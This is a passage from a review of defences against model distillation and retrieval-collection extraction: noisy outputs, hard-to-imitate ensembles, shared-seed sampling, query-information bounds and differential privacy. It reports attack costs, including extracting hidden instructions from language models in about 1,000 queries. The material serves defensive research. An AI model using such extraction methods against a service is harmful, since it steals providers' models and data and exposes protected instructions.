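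However, a constant error doesn't make the copy worse than the service users receive, because both have the same error. The extractor could also probably detect the shift by checking a few answers independently. Wang and colleagues' Order Disguise does make the copy worse than the service when the extractor fits a polynomial, a curve made from powers of the input. It adds errors shaped like a more complicated polynomial, which misleads the extractor into fitting the wrong curve. In simulations with 20 to 500 queries, it was the only one of five options, including no defence, that gave the copy a larger error than users experienced.

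Order Disguise requires the defender to know how the extractor learns, and it calculates the errors from a whole batch of queries. Splitting the batch among several accounts would make that calculation harder. Wang and colleagues leave open how to defend against extractors who choose each query after seeing the last answer.

### Models that are harder to copy

*MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also does not assume that extractors send unusual queries. It replaces an image classifier with three models and averages their predictions. The models are trained to agree with the original on normal images but to be hard to imitate on altered ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, accuracy for ordinary users rose from 94.9% to 95.5%.

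The defence cut the accuracy of a copy from 87.4% to 40.7% when the service returned a probability for every category, but only from 84.7% to 71.0% when it returned just the top category. An accuracy of 71.0% is still good enough for many uses. These attacks used artificial images, so they don't test the case that motivated the defence. Cheng and colleagues did test an attacker with images similar to the training data, and say that MISLEADER often beat other defences by more than five percentage points. They leave testing against attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

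*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes a language model's token probabilities so that a student model trained on its answers learns less. In one result, the original model kept 70% accuracy, while the student performed worse than before training. The drawback is that users no longer get the answers the model would otherwise have given.

Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, avoid that cost by changing only how random choices relate across accounts. A language model normally uses fresh randomness for every answer. Their method works in three steps:

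1. The service assigns each query to a group of queries with similar meanings.
2. It counts how many queries the account has sent to that group.
3. It derives the random seed for the answer from the group and the count.

Each account gets a new seed for every query, so its answers remain independent and have the same distribution as before. But every account's first query to a group uses the same seed, every account's second query uses another shared seed, and so on. Fifty accounts asking similar questions therefore receive similar answers, and the extractor learns less from the extra answers. In the simplest case, with K accounts sending T queries each, the bound on the student's error shrinks like 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT).

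The table shows how many percentage points students gained from training on the answers.

| Test | Student | Normal sampling | Shared seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school maths) | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.8 | 19.1 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| MATH (harder maths) | Llama-3.1-8B | 14.6 | 8.9 |
| MATH (harder maths) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 26.5 | 21.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 8.5 |

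Students kept between 56% and 81% of the gain. The test also favoured the defence, because the extractor sent ten versions of every question. An extractor with many different questions would probably lose less of the gain. In the image experiments, lower scores mean more realistic pictures. The student's score rose from 8.5 to 29.8 with full sharing, but only to 9.2 when sharing and grouping accuracy both fell to 70%.

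An extractor could also send all similar questions through one account, as Diao and colleagues acknowledge. That would restore independent answers, but each account would then cover a narrow range of topics and be easier to detect through passive monitoring. The two defences may therefore work better together than alone.

MISLEADER and shared seeds both protect models, but neither works well for document collections. Someone copying documents gains from each new passage, whatever random seed the generator uses to describe it. Even with a shared seed, two accounts that ask about different policies will retrieve different policies.

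### Bits per query

A limit that covers both models and documents comes from counting information. Kaneko and Baldwin, in *Bits Leaked per Query*, a paper for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, relate the number of queries an attack needs to the information in each answer. Suppose a secret has K equally likely values, each answer reveals at most I bits about it, and the attacker accepts a failure probability of p. Then the attacker needs at least

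((1 − p) log₂ K − 1) / I

queries. Kaneko and Baldwin also give a simpler bound, log₂(1/p)/I, but it fails for some small secrets. An answer that reveals a yes-or-no secret outright leaks one bit and ends the search after one query, while the simpler formula would require about seven at p = 1%.

To apply the first formula to a collection, suppose that each 100-word passage contains 600 bits that an outsider couldn't guess, or about one bit per character. A collection of 10,000 passages then holds 6 million bits. If every answer reveals five whole passages, or 3,000 bits, copying everything with a 10% chance of failure takes at least 1,800 queries. If the service restates only what answers the question and reveals 100 bits per answer, copying everything takes at least 54,000 queries. An extractor who wants only the main facts needs far fewer bits.

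Kaneko and Baldwin measured how extra output affects the number of queries needed to attack a language model, including attempts to recover hidden instructions. The attacks took about 1,000 queries when the service returned only its answer, about 100 when it added token probabilities, and a few dozen when it revealed the model's full reasoning. A retrieval service could similarly reduce leakage by withholding similarity scores and source passages, but users who need to check an answer would lose access to the sources.

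Differential privacy also limits information in this sense. With δ = 0 and a total ε of 10, as in MURAG, all answers together can reveal at most 14.4 bits about one document beyond what the rest of the collection reveals. That is enough to confirm that the document is in the collection, but it is only about 2% of the 600 bits in the example passage, too little for an extractor to recover the passage's unique wording.
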